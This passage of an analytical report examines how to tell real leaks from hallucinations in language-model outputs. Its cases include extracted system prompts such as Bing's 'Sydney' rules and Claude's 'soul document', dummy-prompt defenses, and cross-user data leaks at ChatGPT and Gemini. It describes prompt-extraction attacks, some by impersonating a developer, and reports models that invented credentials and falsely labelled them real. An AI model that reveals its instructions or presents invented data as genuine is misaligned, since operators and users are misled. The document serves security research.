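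A matched comparison on an open model could settle much of this. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can make sure the context contains no system prompt, ask for one many times, and score the answers the same way. The share of such tests that reach 0.7 would be the threshold's false-positive rate. *Just Ask* doesn't include this comparison, so this rate is unknown for its threshold.

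*The curious case of Bedrock's GPT deployment*, by andersonbcdefg, describes trying OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on the test page of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Without any system prompt from the user, the model behaved as if it had strange hidden instructions, such as to start each word with a different letter. The writer first concluded that Bedrock was secretly inserting random prompts, but after consulting other people, wrote in an addendum that more likely there was no prompt and the model had hallucinated one.

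Only Amazon could confirm that. If the addendum is right, a model can invent a system prompt and also act on it, so behavior that fits an extracted prompt isn't independent evidence that the prompt is real. But the inventions in this case varied from one conversation to the next, so asking again would have exposed them.

### How an invention can repeat

Other invented prompts may be the same across attempts. The calculation at the start of this section gave an inventing model's most likely token a probability of 0.9, but some text is far more predictable. The web contains many published and leaked system prompts, and a model trained on them can learn how one usually begins. If it gives each token of a standard 20-token opening a probability of 0.99, it will write the same opening in 82% of attempts, even with no system prompt in its context to copy.

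Part of an extraction can be genuine and part invented. In *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, Willison quotes Richard Weiss, who extracts system prompts as a hobby, as saying he is used to models since Claude 4 hallucinating sections at the beginning of their system messages. Confirming the middle of an extraction therefore doesn't show that its opening is genuine.

Weiss also found the best-known case in which repetition was misleading about a text's source. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message in late 2025, some answers included a section called "soul overview". He regenerated one answer ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthetical. Judging by repetition, as is usual, would wrongly place this text in the system prompt.

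The text was not part of the system prompt, however, as Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution*. The model had memorized it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's Soul* reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the text was based on a real document that the company had used to train the model.

Before relying on that confirmation, Weiss had considered what he called "consistent hallucination". He couldn't rule it out, but he thought it unlikely because another person, starting from a different context, had obtained some of the same sections word for word. The match was reasonable evidence against a loose invention, but it couldn't show whether the text came from the model's context or its training, since a model can reproduce either reliably. The distinction matters to a developer because editing the system prompt doesn't remove anything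 the model has memorized.

Repetition also fails as a test when a developer plants false text, such as the decoy secrets in the SaTML contest. The model copied these accurately from its context, so repetition could not distinguish them from real secrets.

### A survey of 1,200 applications

One of the largest published estimates of how often system prompts leak also relies on repetition. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. Their counts add up to 1,064 leaking applications out of 1,200, or 89%, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81% to 93.5%.

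To verify a leak, they asked the developer whether the output matched the system prompt, if the developer had given contact details. Otherwise, they sent the same request ten times and checked whether at least seven of the answers were consistent in meaning. Two researchers then reviewed the records separately, and a case counted as a leak only if both agreed.

Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers. Even if each of them had a leaking application in the sample and confirmed the leak, about 700 of the 1,064 cases would still depend on repetition and review.

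The more often a model repeats an invention, the more likely that invention is to pass the seven-in-ten rule. An invention that came up in 36% of answers, like the password Claude gave most often in Irregular's test, would pass only about 3% of the time, while one that appeared in 80% of answers would pass 88% of the time. Since the rule requires only consistent meaning, an invented prompt could pass even if its wording changed at every attempt.

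The two reviewers may not have caught many of these cases, because they had no original prompt to compare against either, and an invented prompt for a travel planner would be about planning travel. The model may also have the application's name or public description in its context, which would help it produce the same plausible instructions each time.

But the survey has an important advantage over *Just Ask* because nearly all of these applications presumably had a system prompt. The platforms exist largely to let developers write one. Since models copy well from their context, most of the 1,064 leaks probably contain some of the real prompt. The survey provides less evidence that the extracted prompts were complete or accurate.

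Specific details are more convincing than general instructions. Yang and colleagues found access secrets, such as keys and private addresses for services, in 1.6% (about 17) of the leaking applications. The prompt of one, a popular travel planner, contained a key for a map service. The developer disabled the key after hearing from the researchers, which confirms the leak much better than ten similar answers could.

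According to the extracted text, about 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. This finding needs more care than others because such instructions are common in published prompts, so a model that invents a system prompt may well include one.

*LLMThief*, a larger survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, reports even higher figures, with 4,099 leaked system prompts across 4,164 applications, or 98% if each application leaked one. The researchers don't explain in their slides how they verified these prompts. They also tested 300 applications that they had set up themselves, where they could check the results against the original prompts, and they extracted nearly all of the prompts in four of the six app stores. That makes a high leak rate credible, but it doesn't show which of the 4,099 prompts from other people's applications were accurate.

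## Checking an extracted system prompt against the original

We have better evidence than another extraction for only a few extracted system prompts. In some cases, the company has confirmed the text or published its own version. In others, such as Zheng and colleagues' extraction from Claude Code, the original was in the software. Even then, a mismatch doesn't always mean that the model invented something, and the model can produce matching text without reading it from its context.

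### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

In February 2023, a day after Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot, a student named Kevin Liu got it to output its hidden instructions. The instructions called the chatbot Sydney and included a rule not to disclose that name. WinBuzzer (2023) reports that some people at first suspected they were a hoax. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the instructions with a different request, posing as a developer. Within a week of Liu's extraction, Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real. According to BGR, it also said Sydney was the internal codename of an earlier chat project.

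Von Hagen's result was reasonable evidence against a hoax, but it wasn't fully independent. Liu's list was already online and Bing could search the web, so the second extraction could have been a copy of the first. The chatbot later found von Hagen's own post about the instructions when he asked what it thought of him. Microsoft's general confirmation that the rules were real removes that doubt for the list as a whole, but it doesn't show that every line is accurate.

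The case also shows why a failed attempt to reproduce an extraction is weak evidence of hallucination. WinBuzzer reports that Microsoft seemed to have fixed the fault by the end of that first week. A tester who tried the same request the next day might well have concluded that Liu's list was hallucinated.

### Prompts that companies publish

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization. Most companies publish nothing comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no system prompt transparency at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and that Meta and DeepSeek didn't disclose the prompts of their own hosted services.

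The published prompts are also incomplete. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison compared Anthropic's version with a copy extracted by someone known as Pliny. The copy began with the same material but then described Claude's tools, which the published version leaves out. The instructions for web search alone came to 6,471 tokens. The matching opening makes the rest of the copy more credible but can't confirm that it is accurate.

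A user can check some of the unpublished material by testing it. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4.7 for exact copies of its tool descriptions, it listed 23 tools by name. Asking Claude to use one of them tests whether that tool exists, though it doesn't show that the wording of the description is right.

Even the core of the prompt may differ from the published text. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the prompt updates don't apply to the API. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, whereas the app's prompt names the exact model. A tester who compares an API extraction with the app's prompt is therefore using the wrong original.

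Prompts also change between versions. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists the differences between Anthropic's prompts of February and April 2026. The April prompt added a section on disordered eating and dropped a reminder of who is president and a list of words to avoid. A perfect copy of the February prompt would therefore look partly invented if compared with the April prompt. This makes version changes a more plausible, though still unconfirmed, explanation for the discrepancies that Zhang and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt.

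The worst mismatch involved xAI. After Grok posted antisemitic content in July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company updated by hand. A tester who had extracted the line earlier and checked it against that history would have rejected a real instruction as a hallucination.

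A match can also be misleading if the original prompt has been published. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, got it to output part of what looked like its prompt. Willison notes that it may have found the regular Grok 4 prompt through a web search. A model trained after a prompt was published could also have memorized it. The tester should at least switch off web search and look for details that were never public.

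### The document about Claude's character

The best-documented confirmation of an extracted text concerns the "soul overview" that Richard Weiss got from Claude Opus 4.5, though that text wasn't in the system prompt. To check for hallucination, Weiss regenerated one answer ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthetical.

This evidence is stronger when the answer is longer. If the answer had 300 tokens, the model would need to give each token an average probability of about 0.9998 for ten new answers to have even a 50% chance of all matching the first. A model can reach that average when it copies or recites a text, but almost certainly not when it makes up a detailed document. The missing parenthetical hardly weakens this evidence.

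Repeating the extraction couldn't show that the text came from training, but the text's length was a clue. Willison puts it at 14,000 tokens, at least four times as long as the published Opus 4.5 system prompt. The length wasn't conclusive either, because unpublished tool descriptions can make a real prompt several times longer than its published version.

A request through the API would have been a better test, because Anthropic's app prompts don't apply there. If the model still produced the document, it would probably have learned the text in training. Some doubt would remain, because a company can also add a hidden prompt to API requests, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

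Willison had seen the document earlier but didn't write about it until Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed it. She said Claude's training on it included supervised learning, which means training on examples of the desired output. She wrote that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate" but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Askell thought the odd title came from Claude picking up on "soul doc", the name people at Anthropic had come to use for the text.

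In January 2026, Anthropic published what it now calls Claude's constitution. According to Willison, it has more than 35,000 tokens, so the text Weiss recovered is at most about 40% as long. This comparison doesn't show how much of the original he recovered. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the company may have added much of the difference after training Opus 4.5. The model may also have left out passages. Settling this would require the version used in training, which may differ a good deal from the published one.

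Askell's statement is therefore still the best evidence that Weiss's text is accurate. It is good evidence because she had worked on the document herself, but it is a general judgment about several extractions. It supports the claim that Weiss's text was substantially real, but doesn't show that any particular sentence is accurate.

### Comparing answers instead of texts

A tester with no original can still check whether a candidate prompt would make the model behave as the service does. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe how it works:

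1. Send a set of questions to the service several times each, and send the same questions to the same model running with the candidate prompt.
2. Convert every answer to an embedding, average the embeddings in each group, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages.
3. For each question, pool the answers from both groups, divide them at random into two new groups, and compute the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
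4. Calculate the share of these random divisions whose similarity is as low as the real one, or lower:

p = number of random divisions with similarity ≤ the real similarity / number of random divisions

If both groups of answers came from the same prompt, the real division should look like the random ones. If only 12 of 1,000 random divisions have a similarity as low as the real one's, p is 0.012, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 the tester concludes that the prompts differ. If p is above the threshold, the result is "insufficient evidence", not a confirmed match. A tester who asks too few questions may get that result for almost any candidate prompt.

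Kröger and Barkett used the test for a different purpose, to detect when a company has changed a chatbot's prompt to give it an ideological slant. Their counts, added up across models, give some idea of its error rates at a threshold of 0.05:

| Change to the prompt | Comparisons with different prompts | Differences missed | Comparisons with identical prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
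| An added religious viewpoint, three models | 231 | 9 | 69 | 3 |
| A concealed belief in a conspiracy theory, three models | 186 | 1 | 114 | 2 |
| A Christian slant added to Grok 4's published prompt | 37 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The test missed 2.2% of the differences and raised a false alarm in 2.6% of the comparisons with identical prompts. For someone checking a leak, a missed difference means accepting a wrong prompt. These rates are probably too optimistic for that use, because the researchers knew what they had changed and chose questions on related topics. A tester doesn't know which part of an extraction is wrong. If the candidate lacks a rule about refunds, only questions about refunds are likely to reveal it. The Grok result also covers only one altered prompt, which was used in all 37 comparisons.

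The test can also be too sensitive. According to Kröger and Barkett, Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. A nearly accurate extraction could therefore fail because of a few wrong words.

The tester also has to run the same model in the same way as the service. *AgentProv* (2026) scanned 75 versions of models available through OpenRouter and found that 44% deviated from the model's official template for formatting conversations, in some cases by adding a hidden system prompt. In its experiments, a system message containing a single space changed the result of an existing text-based test on three of five models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a related test that detects retrained, compressed or replaced models as well as altered prompts. A rejection may therefore be unrelated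 to the candidate prompt.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, offer a more tolerant method, meant for developers who suspect that someone has copied their prompt. It measures whether the suspect's answers are closer to those of the original prompt than answers from an unrelated prompt in the same field are:

gap = similarity of suspect and original − similarity of unrelated prompt and original

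The method separated copies from unrelated prompts with an average AUC of 0.876 when both services used the same model, and 0.725 when they used different models. Paraphrasing the prompt barely affected detection, and in one experiment imperfect extractions were easier to match than careful paraphrases. The method did much worse on short answers, where adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547.

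Chen and colleagues recommend asking 25 questions and reporting a copy if the gap is positive for most of them. They calculate that this detects more than 99.9% of copies. But they expect the gap for an unrelated prompt to average about zero. If that gap is positive half the time, the majority rule would wrongly flag about half of unrelated prompts. Requiring 18 of the 25 gaps to be positive would reduce that to about 2%, and would still detect about 85% of copies if the questions are independent.

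This method tolerates differences in wording, which makes it useful against copying but a poor check of an extraction's exact text. An invented prompt for a travel planner may produce answers much like those of the real prompt. A match is evidence that the candidate describes roughly the right job, but little more.

### Defenses that return a false prompt

Some published defenses give the attacker a different text instead of refusing. In *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024), the operator measures how probable each answer is under the real prompt and compares this with the probabilities of typical answers written with and without that prompt. If the answer seems to reveal the prompt, the model writes a new answer using a dummy prompt instead. The dummy has the same length and form as the real prompt but contains only generic instructions, which the model helped draft.

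This could produce a convincing false extraction, because the dummy may come back unchanged every time, like the decoy secrets in the SaTML contest. Jiang and colleagues tuned the defense to let through about 5% of the answers that depend on the real prompt. If a full copy of the real prompt occasionally gets through too, a tester who judges by agreement between repeated extractions will probably keep the dummy and discard the real prompt.

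The researchers also ran Llama 3.1 8B without a system prompt, a comparison that *Just Ask* lacked. They sent it extraction requests and compared its answers with the prompts they were trying to protect. The average similarity was 0.73, the same as with the real prompt and PromptKeeper. With the real prompt and no defense, it was 0.91. These figures show that similarity can exceed 0.7 when nothing has leaked, but they don't directly test *Just Ask*'s threshold of 0.7, because that paper used a different embedding and measured agreement between answers. The share of matching words was more informative, at 56% with the real prompt and no defense and 13% with no system prompt.

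Other defenses replace the prompt itself. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a disguised version meant to have the same effect on the model. In the paper's example, an extraction request that recovered the whole ordinary prompt recovered only a short role description from the disguised one, without the critical instructions. A tester could easily mistake this description for a complete, very simple prompt. ProxyPrompt, another such defense, optimizes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. As Zheng and colleagues point out, this requires access to the model's weights, so a developer who rents a model through an API can't use it.

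Outsiders can probably best detect a dummy prompt by comparing the service's answers with those of a model given the extracted prompt. The service still follows its real instructions in ordinary conversations, so a dummy prompt should produce noticeably different answers to ordinary questions. The operator can check the extracted prompt directly against the original.

### How serious a confirmed leak is

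Once someone has confirmed an extracted prompt, the severity of the leak depends mostly on what the prompt contains. OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret and states that disclosure is not the real risk. It adds that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application, even if they never see the exact wording.

In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt for a bank's chatbot gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank's own servers enforce the limit, a customer gains little by learning it. If only the chatbot enforces it, the bank has a serious flaw that hiding the number wouldn't fix. A red team should therefore report whether it could exceed the limit, which matters much more than whether it could read the limit.

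Zhang and colleagues also concluded that "prompts are not secrets", because neither filters nor instructions reliably stopped their extractions. Prompts can still be valuable, and Chen and colleagues treat them as intellectual property because a competitor who extracts one can build a similar product without doing the work. A company whose application is little more than a prompt could reasonably rate a confirmed leak as a serious business loss even if it creates no security problem.

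OWASP's position also affects which parts of an extraction most need checking. If the prompt contains an access key, the issuer should check the key at once, even if nobody ever confirms the rest. It hardly matters whether every sentence is accurate when the prompt only sets a friendly tone.

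## Apparent data from other users, account memory and files

An application usually uses the same system prompt for every user, but the rest of the context can include notes from a user's earlier conversations and files they uploaded. If the application fetches the wrong person's notes, the model may repeat them accurately to a stranger. The fault is then in the software around the model, which has itself worked normally.

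### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

The best-documented mix-up of this kind happened on March 20, 2023, when some ChatGPT users could see titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI traced it to redis-py, the library its server used to fetch temporarily stored user data. The server kept a pool of open connections to that data and used each connection for many requests in turn. The fault had four steps:

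1. The server sent a request for one user's data.
2. It canceled the request before reading the reply.
3. The reply stayed in the connection, which went back into the pool.
4. A request for another user's data used the same connection and picked up the leftover reply.

Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, so the second user got an error. When the type matched, ChatGPT treated the data as valid and showed it to the second user. At 1 a.m. that day, OpenAI had made a server change that caused a spike in canceled requests, which gave every connection a small chance of returning bad data.

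The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. These included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes that strangers saw very few people's details, because they would have had to open a particular account page or a misdirected email.

Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data* reports that titles of other users' conversations appeared in the ChatGPT sidebar. Ordinary software fills the sidebar from stored records, so there was no need to ask whether the model had hallucinated the titles. OpenAI could also combine several sources of data to work out which users the fault had affected. A screenshot of the same titles in a chatbot's reply would have been much weaker evidence of a leak.

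### Faults that reach the reply

Another user's data can get into a reply through retrieval. An application with memory searches its stored notes for anything relevant to the user's question and adds the results to the context. If everyone's notes are in one store and the search ignores who owns them, a question about a medical appointment may bring up a stranger's appointment. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments by Mudgal and colleagues that produced this leak with made-up users. Dividing the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result could block the leak on its own.

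Data can also leak through caches, which companies that run models use to save some of the work of processing a text in case the same text comes up again. *Vertex API with context cache leaks prompt state between generateContent calls*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a test of such a cache on Vertex, Google's cloud service for running models. The test program sent Gemini a picture of a cat and asked what it was, then did the same with a picture of a dog. With the cache in use, Gemini answered "cat" both times. It answered correctly without the cache, and also through Google's other interface.

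Those correct answers serve as a control, because a model that was bad at recognizing dogs would have failed without the cache too. But both pictures came from the same customer, so the test doesn't show that data passed between customers.

In *Image caching leads to wrong behavior of gemini?*, a second developer, hedy, reports that Gemini kept describing the last of the sample images hedy had cached instead of the user's picture, and sometimes described an image that didn't exist. hedy could recognize the samples, but the text alone wasn't enough to tell whether Gemini had invented an unknown image or, in principle, described someone else's picture.

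Shared caches can also reveal information through response times, which Gu and Hashimoto studied as a form of attack. A cached prompt gets a faster response, so a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent the same prompt. The model can't hallucinate this evidence because it consists of measured times rather than generated text.

The most detailed forum report is *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*. A developer used Gemini to turn research notes on a stock into a structured profile. Two runs almost two hours apart used different notes, yet 20 of the 24 fields in the two profiles matched exactly. The second profile gave a share price of $14.23, which was the price in the first run's notes. The second run's notes gave $14.26. The developer searched the second request as sent and found none of the first run's figures in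 it.

This is strong evidence against invention, because a model writing a new profile would be very unlikely to produce the same twenty fields, including figures it hadn't received. The cause is still unknown. The two replies had different identifiers, and neither listed any cache use. The developer's records don't cover what happened on Google's servers.

The developer could also compare the stray text with the original because it was their own, which most people who report leaks can't do. If it had come from a stranger's request, they would have seen only a profile with some wrong figures. Testers can set up the same comparison by planting a marker in one of their own accounts and looking for it from another.

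### When the stray text belongs to nobody you know

On June 5, 2026, users of the Claude API reported getting replies that seemed to answer other people's prompts. According to cside's *AI API security* (2026), one person's task appeared in a reply to an unrelated user. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026) points out that Anthropic's incident report listed elevated errors on five models and didn't mention exposure of customer data. TechRound reported that Anthropic was investigating the claim.

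cside, which sells browser security software, thinks the reports are consistent with a mix-up between customers but stresses that Anthropic hasn't confirmed one. The reports might also fit a fault that lost or damaged the users' prompts and left the model to answer a question nobody had asked. The most useful outside witness would be someone who recognized the stray prompt as their own.

Researchers at the security company hCaptcha had no such witness when they got a suspicious reply from Google's Gemini API. The company's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) describes how they tried to check it. They had deliberately triggered an error, and the reply looked like another user's coding prompt. It contained a Jupyter notebook (a document that combines code with its output) for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They note that with an ordinary program, the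 output alone would often have been enough to confirm a leak.

Their inputs had nothing to do with programming or machine learning, and they would have expected a hallucination to be closer to what they had typed. The mismatch rules out copying from the prompt but is weak evidence against invention. Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output web text unrelated to their prompts, and a model in an error state could perhaps invent a generic notebook that is equally unrelated.

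The researchers then searched the web for the distinctive parts of the notebook and found no identical text. This makes it only slightly less likely that the model had memorized a public page, because web searches miss a lot of training data.

The notebook's content was more informative. It imported a tool from a module that doesn't exist. It also created a table of 40,000 by 146,144 numbers, which would take up about 47 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Most computers would have run out of memory at that point, but the notebook printed the table's dimensions and reported memory errors only later. One step tried to split text that an earlier step had already split into words. This should have stopped the program, but the next results looked fine.

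However, hCaptcha points out that someone could have edited the notebook after running it, or pasted together results from several runs. Some of the notebook's numbers also matched a well-known public collection of 50,000 film reviews, but a model could easily have learned those numbers from other notebooks.

The contradictions are good evidence that nobody ran this code as shown, but weaker evidence about how it reached hCaptcha, because people often paste AI-written code into coding assistants. One model could have invented the notebook, a user could have submitted it to Gemini, and a fault could have sent it to hCaptcha, which would make the text both a hallucination and a real leak.

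Google couldn't reproduce the behavior and eventually concluded that it might be a hallucination, which hCaptcha agrees is possible. Hallucination seems the more likely explanation, but an outsider can't determine much more than that.

*Training Data Vomit* (2026), a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, makes a stronger claim about Gemini with less support. Its writer reports that an unusual prompt made the Gemini feature in Google Search output working code, a personal blog post, and real people's names and email addresses. The writer argues that models don't hallucinate well-structured code or coherent personal writing, but chatbots write both every day. The post doesn't match any of the output to an original. It also calls the material both training data and users' production logs, which would point to different faults.

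Google closed the report as intended behavior. The writer says the prompt later stopped working and treats this as an admission. But a company can have other reasons to stop a model from producing pages of unrelated text. Some of the output may well have been memorized training text, but so far only the writer claims there was a leak.

### The ChatGPT report that OpenAI reopened

In 2026, OpenAI paid for a report from Uzonyi that reviewers had first closed. He was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it output what looked like another person's medical information, unrelated to anything in his account. He reported this through Bugcrowd, which handles security reports for companies, as a failure to keep users' data separate.

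A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible, saying it lacked enough information to repeat the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Such proof is hard for an outsider to provide, because it would probably mean tracking down the patient. Uzonyi filed a follow-up insisting that the data was real, and the reviewers marked it as a duplicate. He then filed another report, labeled urgent.

After that, the reviewers reopened the report. They told Uzonyi that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". They rated it P1, or critical, and OpenAI paid $2,000 and fixed it.

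It is less clear whether the medical information was real. In his abstract, Uzonyi writes that OpenAI later confirmed the output as authentic session and file data belonging to another user, but according to a statement further down the same page, OpenAI did not confirm this, or that the output contained personal or health information. The rating and the payment don't settle this, because the reviewers had validated a technical issue, and a company can pay for a dangerous fault without establishing whose data it exposed.

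The account is also inconsistent about how OpenAI validated the issue. Uzonyi writes in one place that the validation depended on checking internal logs, and in another that this is his own unconfirmed inference.

He suggests that a cache may have mixed up two users' text, or that a search of uploaded files may not have been limited to the user's own files. He links the second possibility to the output's file-like structure. He ran no controlled tests to distinguish the two, and OpenAI hasn't published the cause.

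Uzonyi recommends that companies not close such reports just because they can't reproduce them, and that someone with access to the logs first compare the output with real records. This is sensible, because failing to reproduce the output may only mean that the fault is hard to trigger, and the comparison can show whether the data is real. He also argues that specific and consistent personal details should prompt this comparison, but his reason, that a model would rarely invent them coherently, is doubtful.

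### Real memories next to invented keys

Arjun, a security engineer, tested AI Fiesta, an application that lets users ask several models the same question. He used only his own paid account and didn't try any of the credentials that appeared.

Arjun began with an audit-style prompt. Some models refused it, but another returned what looked like internal operating rules and tool descriptions. He doesn't treat these as proof of a real system prompt, but they were convincing enough for him to keep testing.

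He then asked about files with generic names that suggested sensitive contents. Several models correctly answered that they had no access to files. Another called its answer hypothetical but then displayed file paths, a "200 OK" status (a web server's code for a successful request), and what looked like database passwords.

A later reply included true details about Arjun, such as his engineering background and his earlier work with a research team at the security company Zscaler. The application had these in its memory of his account. The reply also included an internal-looking Zscaler hostname and an access key that he had never supplied. He writes that they looked real because they appeared next to facts he knew were true, and that he would otherwise have taken them for random placeholders.

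The true details weren't a leak, because the application was showing Arjun his own information. They are also almost no evidence that the key is real, because a model that finds an employer's name in its context can easily make up a key to go with it. The key is probably invented, but this isn't certain because Arjun didn't try to validate it. Zscaler could check whether it is real.

As the conversation went on, the models built on their earlier answers and added incident records, private network addresses and logs of failed connections that were consistent with one another. A model can easily stay consistent here because everything it has already written is in its context. This weakens Uzonyi's argument that coherent detail is a sign of real data.

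Suppose 95% of genuine leaks and 50% of invented ones contain detailed, consistent records. If 1% of reports are genuine, finding such detail in a report raises the probability that it is genuine only to about 1.9%. Detail is still useful because it gives the operator something to look up. A reply that mentions "a patient with diabetes" is nearly impossible to check, but one that gives a patient number and an appointment date may take a few minutes. Uzonyi's recommendation therefore makes sense, although his reason for it is weak.

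### Asking the model where it got the data

Arjun also asked whether the material was real. One reply labeled several items "REAL" and attributed them to named files, while a reply from another model described the same kinds of values as synthetic. When he asked for the full contents of the files, he was told that the values were simulated and that the files didn't exist in the available context.

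This retraction is no better as evidence than the first answer, because the model generated both in the same way. After repeated challenges, a model may well retract a claim whether or not the files exist.

Asking a second model does not help much either. Two models may agree only because they received the same account memory or because one could read the other's answer. Arjun warns that a security analyst could mistake several model outputs for several sources, and then replace working passwords or start an investigation over an invented key. He also warns that a team used to realistic inventions could dismiss data that the application really did retrieve.

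A user can get somewhat better evidence of where a detail came from by changing what the application can access. If the detail disappears when the user turns memory off and returns when they turn it back on, it probably came from memory. They would need to test each setting several times, in new conversations, because replies vary even when the settings stay the same.

### The case for requiring reproduction

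Companies are right to ask for a way to reproduce a leak, because engineers can use it to find the fault and later to confirm that they've fixed it. The cat-and-dog program was about 100 lines long and failed every time in one of Google's regions, so nobody had to judge whether a strange piece of text looked real.

If the company can't reproduce the output, it may have to search other customers' conversations and files for a match. That search would intrude on their privacy and be hard to justify for every invented phone number. Telling the reporter the result can also cause harm. For example, saying that a medical record is genuine confirms private information that the reporter could previously only suspect. Someone could also file false reports to find out whether a particular piece of information is in the company's records.

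Failed attempts to reproduce a rare fault are weak evidence against it. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a reviewer who repeats the prompt 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Many faults also depend on conditions that the reviewer can't recreate. The 2023 ChatGPT fault, for example, depended on canceled requests, which had nothing to do with what the affected user typed.

A good reproduction doesn't guarantee a good response either. In hedy's thread, the developer who also reported the Vertex fault to Google's bug-bounty program writes that the reviewer dismissed it as intended behavior without looking into it. After the developer reported it publicly, someone replied in the thread that the issue was resolved.

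A reasonable compromise would be to require reproduction before a broad search of other people's data, but not before looking up the reported request, which needs only the time of the request and an identifier. According to VPNCentral, Anthropic recommends that API customers quote a request ID when they contact support. The developer with the duplicated stock profiles asked Google for something similar, because a request is long over by the time a user notices a wrong reply.

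### What the operator's records can show

Arjun proposes that the application itself record where information came from. It would attach the source, the time and the user's authorization to each document it retrieves, in a form that the model can't write or alter, and it would label the output as simulated when it retrieves nothing. An operator that keeps such records can answer most of the questions that outsiders can't.

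| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full text the application sent to the model | Whether the string was in the context | Whether a faulty cache added other data later |
| Retrieval record | Which notes or files the application fetched, and whose they were | Whether their contents are true |
| Tool-call record | Whether the application ran a search or opened a file, and what came back | Whether the model reported the result accurately |
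| Cache and connection records | Whether the request received data stored for another one | Whether some other part of the system failed |
| Other users' stored prompts and files | Whether the string exists in someone else's account | How it got into this reply |

No single record is enough in every case. In the cat-and-dog test, the requests from the developers' computer contained the right pictures, so a log of incoming requests would have looked normal. The operator would have needed a record of what the cache supplied after that.

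A retrieval record can also correctly show that a detail came from memory when the detail itself is false. The survey of memory security describes a loop in which an agent repeats or assumes something about a user, and the user's reply reinforces the stored profile. If the agent invented the original assumption, the application may later retrieve it from memory.

Searching stored prompts works best if the operator has kept the text. hCaptcha suggests that hashes might be enough, but a hash of a whole prompt matches only an exact copy, down to the character. The notebook from Gemini was cut off at the end, so even if it was real, Google would have needed to keep either the full text or hashes of shorter passages to find it.

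Finding no match is informative only if the records are complete. An operator that has kept every prompt and file for the relevant period, and finds no match for a long, distinctive passage, can be fairly confident that the passage didn't come from another user. If the operator deletes prompts after a few days, the passage may have been in one of the deleted prompts.

Keeping the records needed to investigate a leak can conflict with privacy. cside advises companies that handle regulated data to choose contracts under which the AI provider retains nothing, and to log details of their own requests and responses so that they can tell a model's mistake from a leak. Retaining nothing limits how much can leak, but it also removes the records the provider would need to investigate. The customer's logs can only partly replace those records, because they show what the customer sent and received but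 not whose data the provider's servers may have mixed in.

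## How often reported leaks are real

To find out how often reported leaks are real, someone would have to check every report in a defined set, such as all those a company received in one year, against evidence that doesn't come from the model, and publish how many they couldn't resolve. Suppose a company receives 200 reports, confirms 30, refutes 50 and can't settle the other 120. If it leaves out the unresolved reports, it will report that 37.5% were real, but the true rate could be from 15% to 75%.

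The closest published figures don't meet these conditions. The table gives one for each kind of data. In all four studies, the researchers generated the candidates themselves, so none of the figures covers reports that testers sent to a company.

| Kind of data | Share confirmed | Out of | Check | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized text | 33.5% | 1,800 GPT-2 passages ranked as likely to be memorized | Web search by hand, and OpenAI's search of the training data | Carlini and colleagues, 2020 |
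| Personal data | 85.8% | About 2,950 ChatGPT outputs with apparent personal data | Match in a 9-terabyte index of public text | Nasr and colleagues, 2023 |
| Credentials | 7.4% | 2,702 well-formed strings from Copilot | Search of GitHub | Huang and co-authors, 2023 |
| System prompts | 68–95%, depending on the model | The best guess at each of a set of known prompts | Comparison with the original | Zhang and colleagues, 2023 |

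The average of the four rows, around 50%, has no useful meaning because the rows count different things. A phone number "confirmed" in an index is much weaker evidence than a system prompt that matches the original. An average would also have to weight each kind of data by its share of reports, which probably differs between red teams.

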